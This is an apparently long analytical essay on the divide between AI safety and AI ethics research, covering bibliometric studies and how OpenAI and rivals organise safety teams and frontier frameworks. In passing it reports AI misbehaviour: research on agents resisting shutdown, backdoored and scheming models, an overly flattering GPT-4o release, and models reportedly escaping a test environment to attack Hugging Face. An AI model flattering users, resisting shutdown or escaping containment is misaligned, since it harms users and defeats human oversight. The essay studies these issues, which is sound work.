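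"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distinguishes its subject from two neighbouring areas of research. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to imprecise speculation, and they described the work of Yudkowsky's institute as more philosophical than their own. They said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but were writing about "another class of problem". Near the end, they list fairness, privacy and abuse among related problems, each with a one-line question and some references.

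The paper presents the related problems as urgent and likely to overlap with accidents, and nothing in it is hostile to that work. Its distance from the futurists was also partly a matter of presentation, since Paul Christiano, a co-author, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and the acknowledgements include Ord and Holden Karnofsky, both prominent effective altruists.

But the paper's definition of an accident also covers some fairness problems, which it lists separately as related problems. Suppose a company wants software to pick the best job applicants, trains it on past hiring decisions and finds that it marks women down. This is an accident by the paper's definition, because the designer had a task in mind and the result was harmful and unexpected. The most likely reason for listing fairness separately is that a different group of people was already studying it.

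That list also included abuse, meaning the use of AI to attack or harm people. Catastrophic-risk researchers later made one kind of abuse, using AI for help with weapons, central to their work, but not fairness. By then they cared more about the size of the possible harm than about whether it was an accident.

Harm to chatbot users fell outside the paper's scope for another reason. According to the paper, systems that only make recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with those that control things directly. That was a sensible judgement in 2016, when few people confided in software, but it gave researchers little reason to study conversations.

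*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard reference. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits it with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each case that existing frameworks handled badly.

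Nearly a decade later, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) asked in *What Is AI Safety?* whether AI safety researchers follow their own stated definition of the field. They distinguish a manifest concept, which people believe they are using, from an operative concept, which actually governs what they include. They argue that the manifest concept in AI safety is often broad, covering any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, while the operative concept often covers only, or mainly, catastrophes from future systems.

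Their evidence is mostly how researchers and organisations describe themselves. Wikipedia's article on AI safety begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. An influential research agenda from 2021 defines the field as work to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These quotations show that the narrow usage is common among prominent people. Hiring decisions, grants and rejected papers would be better evidence of an operative concept, because they show what people included when they had to give something up.

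Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad definition. They think it explains why such varied projects belong to one field and would reduce harm by giving more experts a say in policy. It would cover users' over-reliance on chatbots, which appears in one of the catalogues of harms they cite, but not all of AI ethics. Some AI ethicists ask whether anyone has the right to hold a certain power, or what a person wronged by an algorithm is owed, and neither question is mainly about preventing harm.

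### Open conflict, 2020 to 2023

The first public fight was between ethics researchers and their employer. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models. They argued that the models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from the internet. They also warned that the models string words together without understanding them, and that readers mistake the fluency for meaning. Few researchers in either community were warning about this effect on users.

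Google told the employees who had co-written the paper to withdraw it or remove their names. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored recent research on saving energy and reducing bias. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and set conditions for staying. In December Google said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. More than a thousand employees signed a protest. Two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

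This gave ethics researchers a reason to distrust anything AI companies said about safety, although nobody from the catastrophic-risk community had a part in it. Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute outside the industry.

The pause letter of March 2023 brought the two communities into direct conflict. Its supporters argued that laboratories were racing to build minds that "not even their creators" could understand or control, and that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to take that risk. The letter's concerns extended beyond extinction to machines flooding people with propaganda and taking over fulfilling jobs. The first work it cited to support its claim that AI poses profound risks was *Stochastic Parrots*.

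Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that the letter treated powerful AI as an agent, when the harm came from what people and companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. They wanted laws that made companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products. They also thought that talk of all-powerful machines advertised the companies' products. On Overthink, Ahmed says Gebru made a similar objection, that people who want to halt AI because it is so powerful are also "fomenting hype".

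In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said experts found it hard to voice this fear, and that a short statement would show how many shared it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that societies can manage several risks at once. Critics saw the executives' signatures as a way to seem responsible while continuing to build the systems.

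The argument then spread beyond the researchers. *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also cites a response, "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well". Kamala Harris, then American vice-president, took up the question when Britain held an AI safety summit that November. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes Harris asking, about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

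The critics' strongest point was about who benefits from talk of extinction, but a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. The signatories were experts in building AI, which does not settle how to weigh a future danger against a present one.

### Why early objections did not stop the split

Some researchers had seen the quarrel coming. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a reconciliation. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the usual labels were part of the problem because they combined four separate dimensions:

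- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover harms of every size or give priority to the largest?

Each of these distinctions is a matter of degree, and a project can be near-term on one and long-term on another. For instance, existing algorithms might make inequality permanent, which would be a long-term effect of current technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that dividing work into near-term and long-term had led researchers to neglect such cases.

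It had also led them to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Bostrom with a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought not, and compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

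The four dimensions are clearly better than the two labels, but they leave out who is harmed. Emotional reliance on a chatbot involves current technology and immediate effects, and each case is much less severe than a pandemic. It therefore matches biased hiring software on capabilities, impacts and extremity, although the victims and the skills needed to help them are different. A researcher using the four dimensions to find neglected subjects could easily have missed emotional reliance.

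Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say what they meant by "near-term", state their assumptions and try to understand other people's motives. Researchers could follow this advice without changing jobs, funders or conferences. By 2020 AI safety had its own donors, forums and training programmes, and AI ethics had its own conferences and university posts. Neither community needed the other's approval for its next grant or paper, and nobody stood to gain much by joining the other.

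Better definitions could not remove the real disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that there is a tension between working on the most extreme problems and working on the best-understood ones, and suggested that it may be a central cause of the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later used the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share venues and divide up the work without asking how the parts affect each other. This arrangement avoids conflict, but both groups may neglect problems that need them to work together.

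## How far apart the two research communities are

By the early 2020s a researcher could build a career in AI safety or AI ethics without dealing with the other field. Two studies have tried to measure how many did. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, looks at which researchers write papers together, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh look mainly at what the papers are about.

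### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The keywords also caught irrelevant work, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics in a test on 225 papers. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check each remaining paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers. On a sample of 120, its decisions matched those of each of two human annotators more than 90% of the time.

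They then built a network linking any two people who had written a paper together. Leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection left 4,564 researchers. They measured homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, as the share of all ties that were within a group. It was 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The overall figure can be higher than both group figures because each tie between the groups counts once in the overall figure but counts against both groups when they are measured separately. For example, if there are 1,000 ties, of which 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each, then 831 of the 1,000, or 83.1%, are within a group. Safety researchers have 638 ties (469 + 169), of which 73.5% are to each other. Ethics researchers have 531 ties (362 + 169),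 of which 68.2% are to each other.

All three figures are correct, but they support different claims. Across the whole network, five in six collaborations stay within one field. For a typical safety researcher, the share is closer to the 73.5%, so roughly one collaboration in four is with someone in the other field.

With these numbers of ties, about 51% would fall within a group even if co-authors paired up at random. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two sets of 1,000 randomised networks. For one set, they kept every tie and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the researchers. For the other, they kept each researcher's number of ties but changed who was tied to whom. The real network was more divided than either kind of random network, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

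#### The authors in the middle

A bigger problem with the headline figure is that Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own count, 51% of the 4,564 researchers in the network are in neither group. They call an author "pure safety" if all the keywords in that person's papers come from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all come from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise. By this definition, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics.

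They don't explain how they counted the ties of the 2,328 mixed authors, but their definitions and numbers leave little doubt. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written one of these papers together, because every paper contains at least one safety or ethics keyword, which would make the author from the other field mixed. If they had simply dropped the mixed authors, homophily would therefore have been 100%.

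They also don't seem to have treated mixed authors as a third group. The arithmetic above works only if every tie is within safety, within ethics or between the two. They report ten sets of these three figures, covering networks of authors and of papers, with different numbers of prominent authors removed. All ten fit that arithmetic to within a tenth of a percentage point, so they must have sorted the mixed authors into safety or ethics, presumably by which keywords were more common in each author's work.

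The 83.1% figure therefore means that most ties join people who lean the same way. Someone with six safety keywords and five ethics keywords probably counts as a safety researcher, so their work with other safety researchers counts as evidence of separation.

The method also makes co-authors more likely to get the same label, because the keywords in a joint paper count towards the label of everyone who wrote it. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference for co-authors from one's own field, so the comparison with chance overstates that preference.

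However, the criteria for "mixed" are loose. The safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics researcher who validated a survey could count as mixed. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so using that one phrase might be enough. Probably far fewer than half of these researchers work in both fields. Only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, which suggests that combining the two subjects in one paper is unusual even among people who know both vocabularies.

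#### The people who connect the fields

After the 83.1% figure, the best-known claim in *Mind the Gap!* is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The table behind this claim ranks authors, not papers. It shows how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the most prominent people. The top 5% of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of these chains.

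The figure is 86.4% when the labels are shuffled and 77.0% when the ties are rewired, so it does not show that the connection is unusually fragile. Most chains in any co-authorship network pass through a few people with many co-authors, whether or not the network contains two camps. AI safety itself has such people. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 AI safety papers by social science doctoral students, found that fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but that they made up over 60% of the quarter who most often connected other people.

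The distances between researchers also suggest a modest gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. But pairs of ethics researchers are connected slightly less often than safety-ethics pairs, at 15.0%, while pairs of safety researchers are connected most often, at 23.6%. By seven steps, the extra distance between the fields is no longer statistically significant. AI ethics is a scattered field, which accounts for some of its apparent distance from AI safety.

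Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding and university departments for the divide, but the conferences are a weaker explanation than they seem. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. General machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 97% of the safety papers and 66% of the ethics papers. Safety researchers seldom publish at the ethics conferences, which took 63 of the 2,182 safety papers. But ethics researchers regularly present at the same conferences as safety researchers and still mostly coauthor papers with people outside that group.

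### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers, about half of them ethics papers from FAccT and AIES. The safety half includes papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so it covers some work that isn't in conference proceedings. It does not include posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

They drew up a list of risks for each field and revised it over three rounds, ending with 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety. They did the same for methods of reducing risk. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three labels, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. The labels from the combined lists show which papers in one field deal with risks listed for the other. Relying on one reader makes the labels consistent, but another reader might have labelled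 some papers differently.

The topics distinct to each field are roughly what its history would predict. Ethics papers deal with racial disparities, facial recognition, surveillance of workers and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions. They often involve the people affected in designing a system, which safety papers almost never do. Safety papers deal with agents that resist shutdown, hidden "backdoors" that make a model misbehave on cue, models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer, and attempts to reverse-engineer the inside of a neural network.

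Both communities study topics such as explaining what AI systems do, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that fail when conditions change. Their methods overlap most in learning what people value and getting systems to act on it. But researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same topic. For example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can use to appeal, while a safety researcher may want one that lets engineers find a dangerous tendency before anyone uses the model. A method that works for the engineers may be useless to the applicant.

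The fields may be getting closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that measures similarity in meaning to compare the titles and abstracts of papers from the two fields year by year, and found that safety papers have been growing more like ethics papers. They point out that some of this may be a change in style, because researchers in both fields now use the same AI writing tools. The papers would also become more alike if both fields had simply moved on to large language models. Neither explanation requires researchers to have learned from the other field, and 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers contain no reference to it.

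Silva and Oduro found a wider gap in how much the fields focus on people. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The researchers were mainly interested in racism, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Their definitions explain some of this gap. They normally classified work on social bias as ethics and did not count a catastrophic risk by itself as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing an engineered pandemic could fall outside the 11%. The definitions do not as easily explain why about 1% of safety papers studied human subjects, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. Even 10% is low for a field concerned with AI's effects on society.

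Their count of safety papers is also a poor measure of catastrophic-risk work. Although they defined safety narrowly, around highly capable systems and severe risks, 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Many interpretability researchers do worry about catastrophe, and a lot of work on weapons appears in company reports. But the techniques in the larger group can also make a chatbot politer or more accurate, so researchers who use them aren't necessarily working on catastrophic risk.

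#### Sycophancy and emotional over-reliance

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk, grouping it with reward hacking and resistance to shutdown as a failure to keep control of a system. They list emotional dependency on AI as an ethics risk, among harms from human-computer interaction such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts triggered by a chatbot.

It is reasonable to study sycophancy and dependency separately, because people who train models have the tools to study a model's behavior, while dependency affects users and suits researchers who study people. But a chatbot that always agrees may be especially easy for a lonely person to depend on. If so, sycophancy and dependency are parts of the same problem, and researchers who follow only one literature will see only the model's poor training or only the user's unhappiness.

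Very few papers in either field dealt with these risks. The label for sycophancy appears 5 times, emotional dependency 17 times, and psychosis or suicidal thoughts 5 times, compared with 97 times for reward hacking and 843 for bias in automated decisions. With numbers this small, how the papers divide between the two fields may partly reflect where a handful of people happened to publish. The collection also stops in July 2025, so it misses later research on chatbots and mental health.

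The low number of papers matters more than how they were filed. The two fields had little to exchange. If each had hundreds of papers on its half of the problem, the remedy would be to introduce the researchers to each other. This fits Abbott's idea of a vacancy better than the idea that the two communities refused to share what they knew.

### The work that neither study counted

Both studies measure research papers, but most user-harm work is not published at FAccT or a machine-learning conference. Roytburg and Miller's published keywords include none for sycophancy, companion chatbots or emotional dependence, so a paper on one of these subjects could enter their network only if it also used another listed term, such as "human feedback" or "human autonomy". Neither study searched psychiatry journals or the main human-computer interaction conferences, where researchers who study distressed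 users may prefer to publish. There may therefore be more user-harm work than these collections suggest, and it may be further from both communities.

Company product teams are missing from this evidence. The 35 sources that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used include prominent safety laboratories, but the laboratories' papers describe research, not the decisions of the people who set a chatbot's personality or approve its release. *What holds AI safety together?* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers in a network of 200 safety papers but were relatively insular. Co-authorship is a poor guide to product decisions, however, because an alignment researcher might argue with a product manager every day without ever writing a paper with one.

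The same goes for trust and safety staff and for most of the clinicians who advise them. Banning an account or rewriting a reply about suicide adds no tie to a co-authorship network. The clinicians who helped OpenAI change ChatGPT's replies and the engineers who used their ratings would not appear in either study for that work.

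## How AI companies divided safety between teams

Research papers contain little about product teams, but AI companies do publish some of the rules that determine which safety staff are consulted before a launch. The most important of these rules are in frontier safety frameworks, in which a company lists severe risks, promises to test its strongest models for them, and explains how it will act on the results.

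Putting a risk on the list creates jobs and a budget, because someone has to design the tests, run them on each major model and build safeguards. If a bad test result can block a model's release, executives who want to launch have to deal with the people who ran the test. Staff working on an unlisted risk can still raise concerns, but the launch goes ahead unless they convince someone senior.

OpenAI is the best company to study because it has published two versions of its framework and many detailed job advertisements, and keeps reorganising its safety teams.

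### OpenAI's three teams

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information, reports that the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems would deal with current models, Preparedness would assess the most capable new ones, and Superalignment, which OpenAI had announced that July, would work on AI more intelligent than people. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* describes the same split.

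Aleksander Mądry, the computer scientist who headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, explained the division in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, by who would do the harm. Safety Systems worried about "bad people exploiting our systems", Superalignment worried about bad AIs harming people, and Preparedness worried about what bad people would be able to do with AI as it improved.

This scheme leaves out a lonely man who talks to ChatGPT all night, because he isn't a bad person and the chatbot isn't plotting against him. Mądry was simplifying for an audience, and a team responsible for current models could have taken on such cases, as Safety Systems later did. But a company that sorts harm by who is to blame has little reason to look for harm that no person or model intended. OpenAI had also just broken up its trust and safety division, whose staff were the most likely to have encountered such users.

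Superalignment had the largest promised budget, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sources later told Fortune that the team never received the promised share.

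Preparedness got something more durable, a set of written rules. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a Senate forum that the company wanted to think about risks "across the spectrum", with his own team driving its work on catastrophic ones. Twelve days later came OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people, and it tracked four categories:

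- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research

The team would rate each category low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower. Each month the team would report to the executives, the board and a new Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. The group would recommend what to do, the chief executive or someone he chose would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

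Preparedness therefore had what Abbott would call an advisory settlement. OpenAI noted that the advisory group could not "filibuster", because the executives could decide without it. The release rule was strict, but the people who wanted to release the model made the final decision on whether it had passed, unless the board overruled them.

### How persuasion left the list

Persuasion was the tracked category closest to user-harm work. A low-risk model would be about as persuasive as a poor article, and a medium-risk model would be about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

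OpenAI illustrated the category with sample tests that had placeholders instead of results. In one, people would have long-running conversations with a digital "friend", either a model or a human, and researchers would compare how much each changed their political beliefs. The test asked about politics because its designers were worried about elections and spies, but it closely resembled an experiment on companion chatbots. With a few more questions, it could also have measured whether people came to depend on the digital friend or saw less of their real friends.

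The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. "Severe harm" now means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a believable causal path to severe harm.
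- Measurable: tests can follow the capability that creates the risk.
- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold above.
- Net new: people could not already do it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations.

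This approach is defensible because a propaganda campaign's success depends on fake accounts, audiences and timing, which laboratory tests cannot capture before release. Investigators who watch how people use the product may well catch more. OpenAI also said its other safety work covers harms below the threshold, and that it set that threshold high so the worst risks would get enough attention.

The criteria suit weapons but fit badly with harms that build up slowly in many separate lives. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the 0.15% whose chats showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent came to about 1.2 million people. If, as an illustration, bad replies led to the deaths of one in 500 of them, 2,400 people would die. That harm would count as severe and irremediable. But the risk might not count as "net new", because suicide is not new, and it would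 be very hard to measure before release.

OpenAI kept studying emotional wellbeing outside the framework, but work outside it had no published threshold that could delay a launch. Ten days after the revision, the company released a version of GPT-4o, then withdrew it within the week because it was too flattering.

OpenAI (2026) brought manipulation back a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to show compliance with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but sets tiers of severity only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, although it had published four levels of persuasion risk in 2023. It still prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing beforehand.

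The examples of manipulation in this document are influence operations and election interference. Its severe risks include those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths "arising from a single incident". That wording would presumably exclude suicides that happen separately, even if there were more than 50 of them.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Both companies had access to much the same science, so they probably disagreed more about what a framework is for than about the evidence.

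Staffing may also have played a part. DeepMind employs philosophers and social scientists, and in 2024 a group of them published a long study of the ethics of AI assistants that covered manipulation and emotional dependence. The company therefore had people who could design tests on the subject. But DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse, so a chatbot could make millions of people dependent on it without reaching the threshold if nobody intended that result.

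### A head of preparedness for mental health?

Mądry moved to work on AI reasoning in 2024. By late 2025 OpenAI faced several lawsuits over users' deaths, and that December its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was hiring a head of preparedness. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reports that Altman described the job in his post as reducing harms including cybersecurity risks and damage to users' mental health.

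The formal advertisement, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness*, describes a different job. The risk areas it names are cyber and bio, and it lists experience in threat modelling, cybersecurity, biosecurity and deceptive models as "nice to have". It mentions mental health only once, in the list of employee benefits. The new head would lead a "small, high-impact team" and run the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for mental health. Altman may have meant to widen the role, but the only duty in the advertisement that would allow this was the general task of refining the framework as new risks appeared.

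OpenAI had staff working on mental health elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* advertises a job on a team whose main subjects include catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* advertises a job building tools to protect vulnerable users. Both jobs are in or support Safety Systems, which also includes Preparedness. In October 2025 OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, but it did not publish a score that would block a release. Mental health therefore had staff responsible for it and at least some budget, but those staff had no clear power over releases.

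### The reorganisation of 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote the goal of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven members to other teams and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He left OpenAI that summer.

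Larger changes followed in July, when Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on a Wired report. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams, also left that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

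Chen's explanation was that OpenAI now trains and releases models much faster, which makes safety work harder to coordinate, and that safety staff should influence a model earlier in its development. He has a point about timing, since someone who first sees a model a week before launch can do little except object. But the people who judge whether a model is safe lose some independence, because they now share a boss with the people who build it.

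The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior people in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, and OpenAI then replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, whom it called head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

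Both accounts say that different people lead the work on different risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters most for risks that span several subjects, such as a model using its hacking skills to escape human control. In the original article, Constantin complained that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI's reply implies that Jain has that overview, though she also runs the rest of safety.

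The reported break-up came soon after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The timing is weak support for the prediction that disasters reopen settlements. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* dates the decision to only days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Chen had put safety under research by 10 July, apparently before that disclosure. OpenAI had also rearranged its safety teams in 2023, 2024 and early 2026 without any comparable accident. It described the latest change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public.

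Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, also left in July, less than a year after joining from Meta. *OpenAI's Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn't Replaced* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on an anonymous source, that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no successor. Her work included how people interact with AI, so it covered part of the problem of emotional reliance. OpenAI responded that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build ethical considerations into its models.

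Within about a week, OpenAI answered two similar criticisms in opposite ways. It named the executive in charge of catastrophic risk and listed the subjects that had leaders, but said no single person was in charge of ethics and presented this as a strength. Spreading ethics across teams could work if each team had someone with the time and standing to object, but OpenAI hasn't said who those people are. But one ethicist in a company of thousands may not have had much influence either.

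### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Outsiders know less about how the other companies divide the work. These companies have published their frameworks, but they have disclosed far less about who could stop a launch because of harm to users.

| Company | Severe risks in its own 2025 framework | Who handles abuse and users' wellbeing | Loss of ethics staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safety Systems shapes the model; user-safety operations staff handle cases | Only dedicated ethicist left in 2026 |
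| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Safeguards team | No similar cut known |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models | Its safety and alignment organisation, with Google's trust and safety staff | Google broke up its Responsible Innovation group in 2024 |
| Microsoft | The same weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous models | Product teams, under rules from the Office of Responsible AI | Ethics and society team cut in 2023 |
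| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | No clear single owner | Responsible Innovation broken up in 2022, Responsible AI in 2023 |

The lists resemble one another partly because the companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Borrowing spreads good ideas, but a company that copies a rival's criteria will also tend to leave out the same harms.

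Anthropic divides the work a little differently from OpenAI. Its Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous capabilities, while its Safeguards team writes and enforces the rules for using Claude, which cover both weapons and self-harm, and consults a crisis-support company about users at risk. This means one team sees both would-be attackers and people in danger. But Anthropic's framework, like OpenAI's, has no threshold for harm to users, so the two kinds of harm still don't have equal weight at launch. Google DeepMind also put long-term alignment and everyday safeguards, such as child safety, in one organisation in a 2024 reorganisation.

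The ethics cuts at Microsoft come closest to what the purity thesis predicts. In 2020 the ethics and society team had about 30 people, who worked with designers on the messy job of applying the company's principles to products. A reorganisation in 2022 cut the team to about seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest early in 2023 but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the principles. Pressure to release products may also explain the cuts. A Microsoft executive had told the team that there was heavy pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and staff who worked inside product teams were the ones in a position to slow that down.

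Meta moved most of its Responsible AI staff into the group building generative AI products, much as OpenAI later put its safety teams under research. It is unclear who was responsible for users' wellbeing after that. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and reported that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

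### Does the more abstract work do better?

OpenAI's job advertisements allow a rough test of whether purer work pays more. The catastrophic-risk jobs are the head of preparedness; *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*; and *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*. Four others deal mostly with users or with AI's effects on society. Of these, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Personality and Model Behavior* (2025) and *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* are research jobs, while *Strategy & Operations, User Safety & Risk Operations* (2025) and *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* are operational. The table also includes the model policy manager, whose team covers both kinds of harm.

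| Work | Mostly concerned with | Base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Preparedness | Catastrophe | $555,000 |
| Researching a chatbot's personality and behaviour | Users | $295,000–530,000 |
| Researching safeguards against extreme threats | Catastrophe | $295,000–445,000 |
| Researching social effects, including people treating AI as human | Users and society | $380,000 |
| Planning user-safety operations | Users | $345,000 |
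| Modelling how extreme threats could unfold | Catastrophe | $325,000 |
| Writing policy for model behaviour | Both | $207,000–295,000 |
| Investigating abuse and other difficult cases | Users | $189,000–280,000 |

These figures don't show that OpenAI pays more for catastrophic-risk work. The researcher on social effects would earn slightly more than $370,000, the midpoint of the range for extreme threats, and the personality researcher could earn even more. The policy manager's single salary range covers work on both weapons and mental health.

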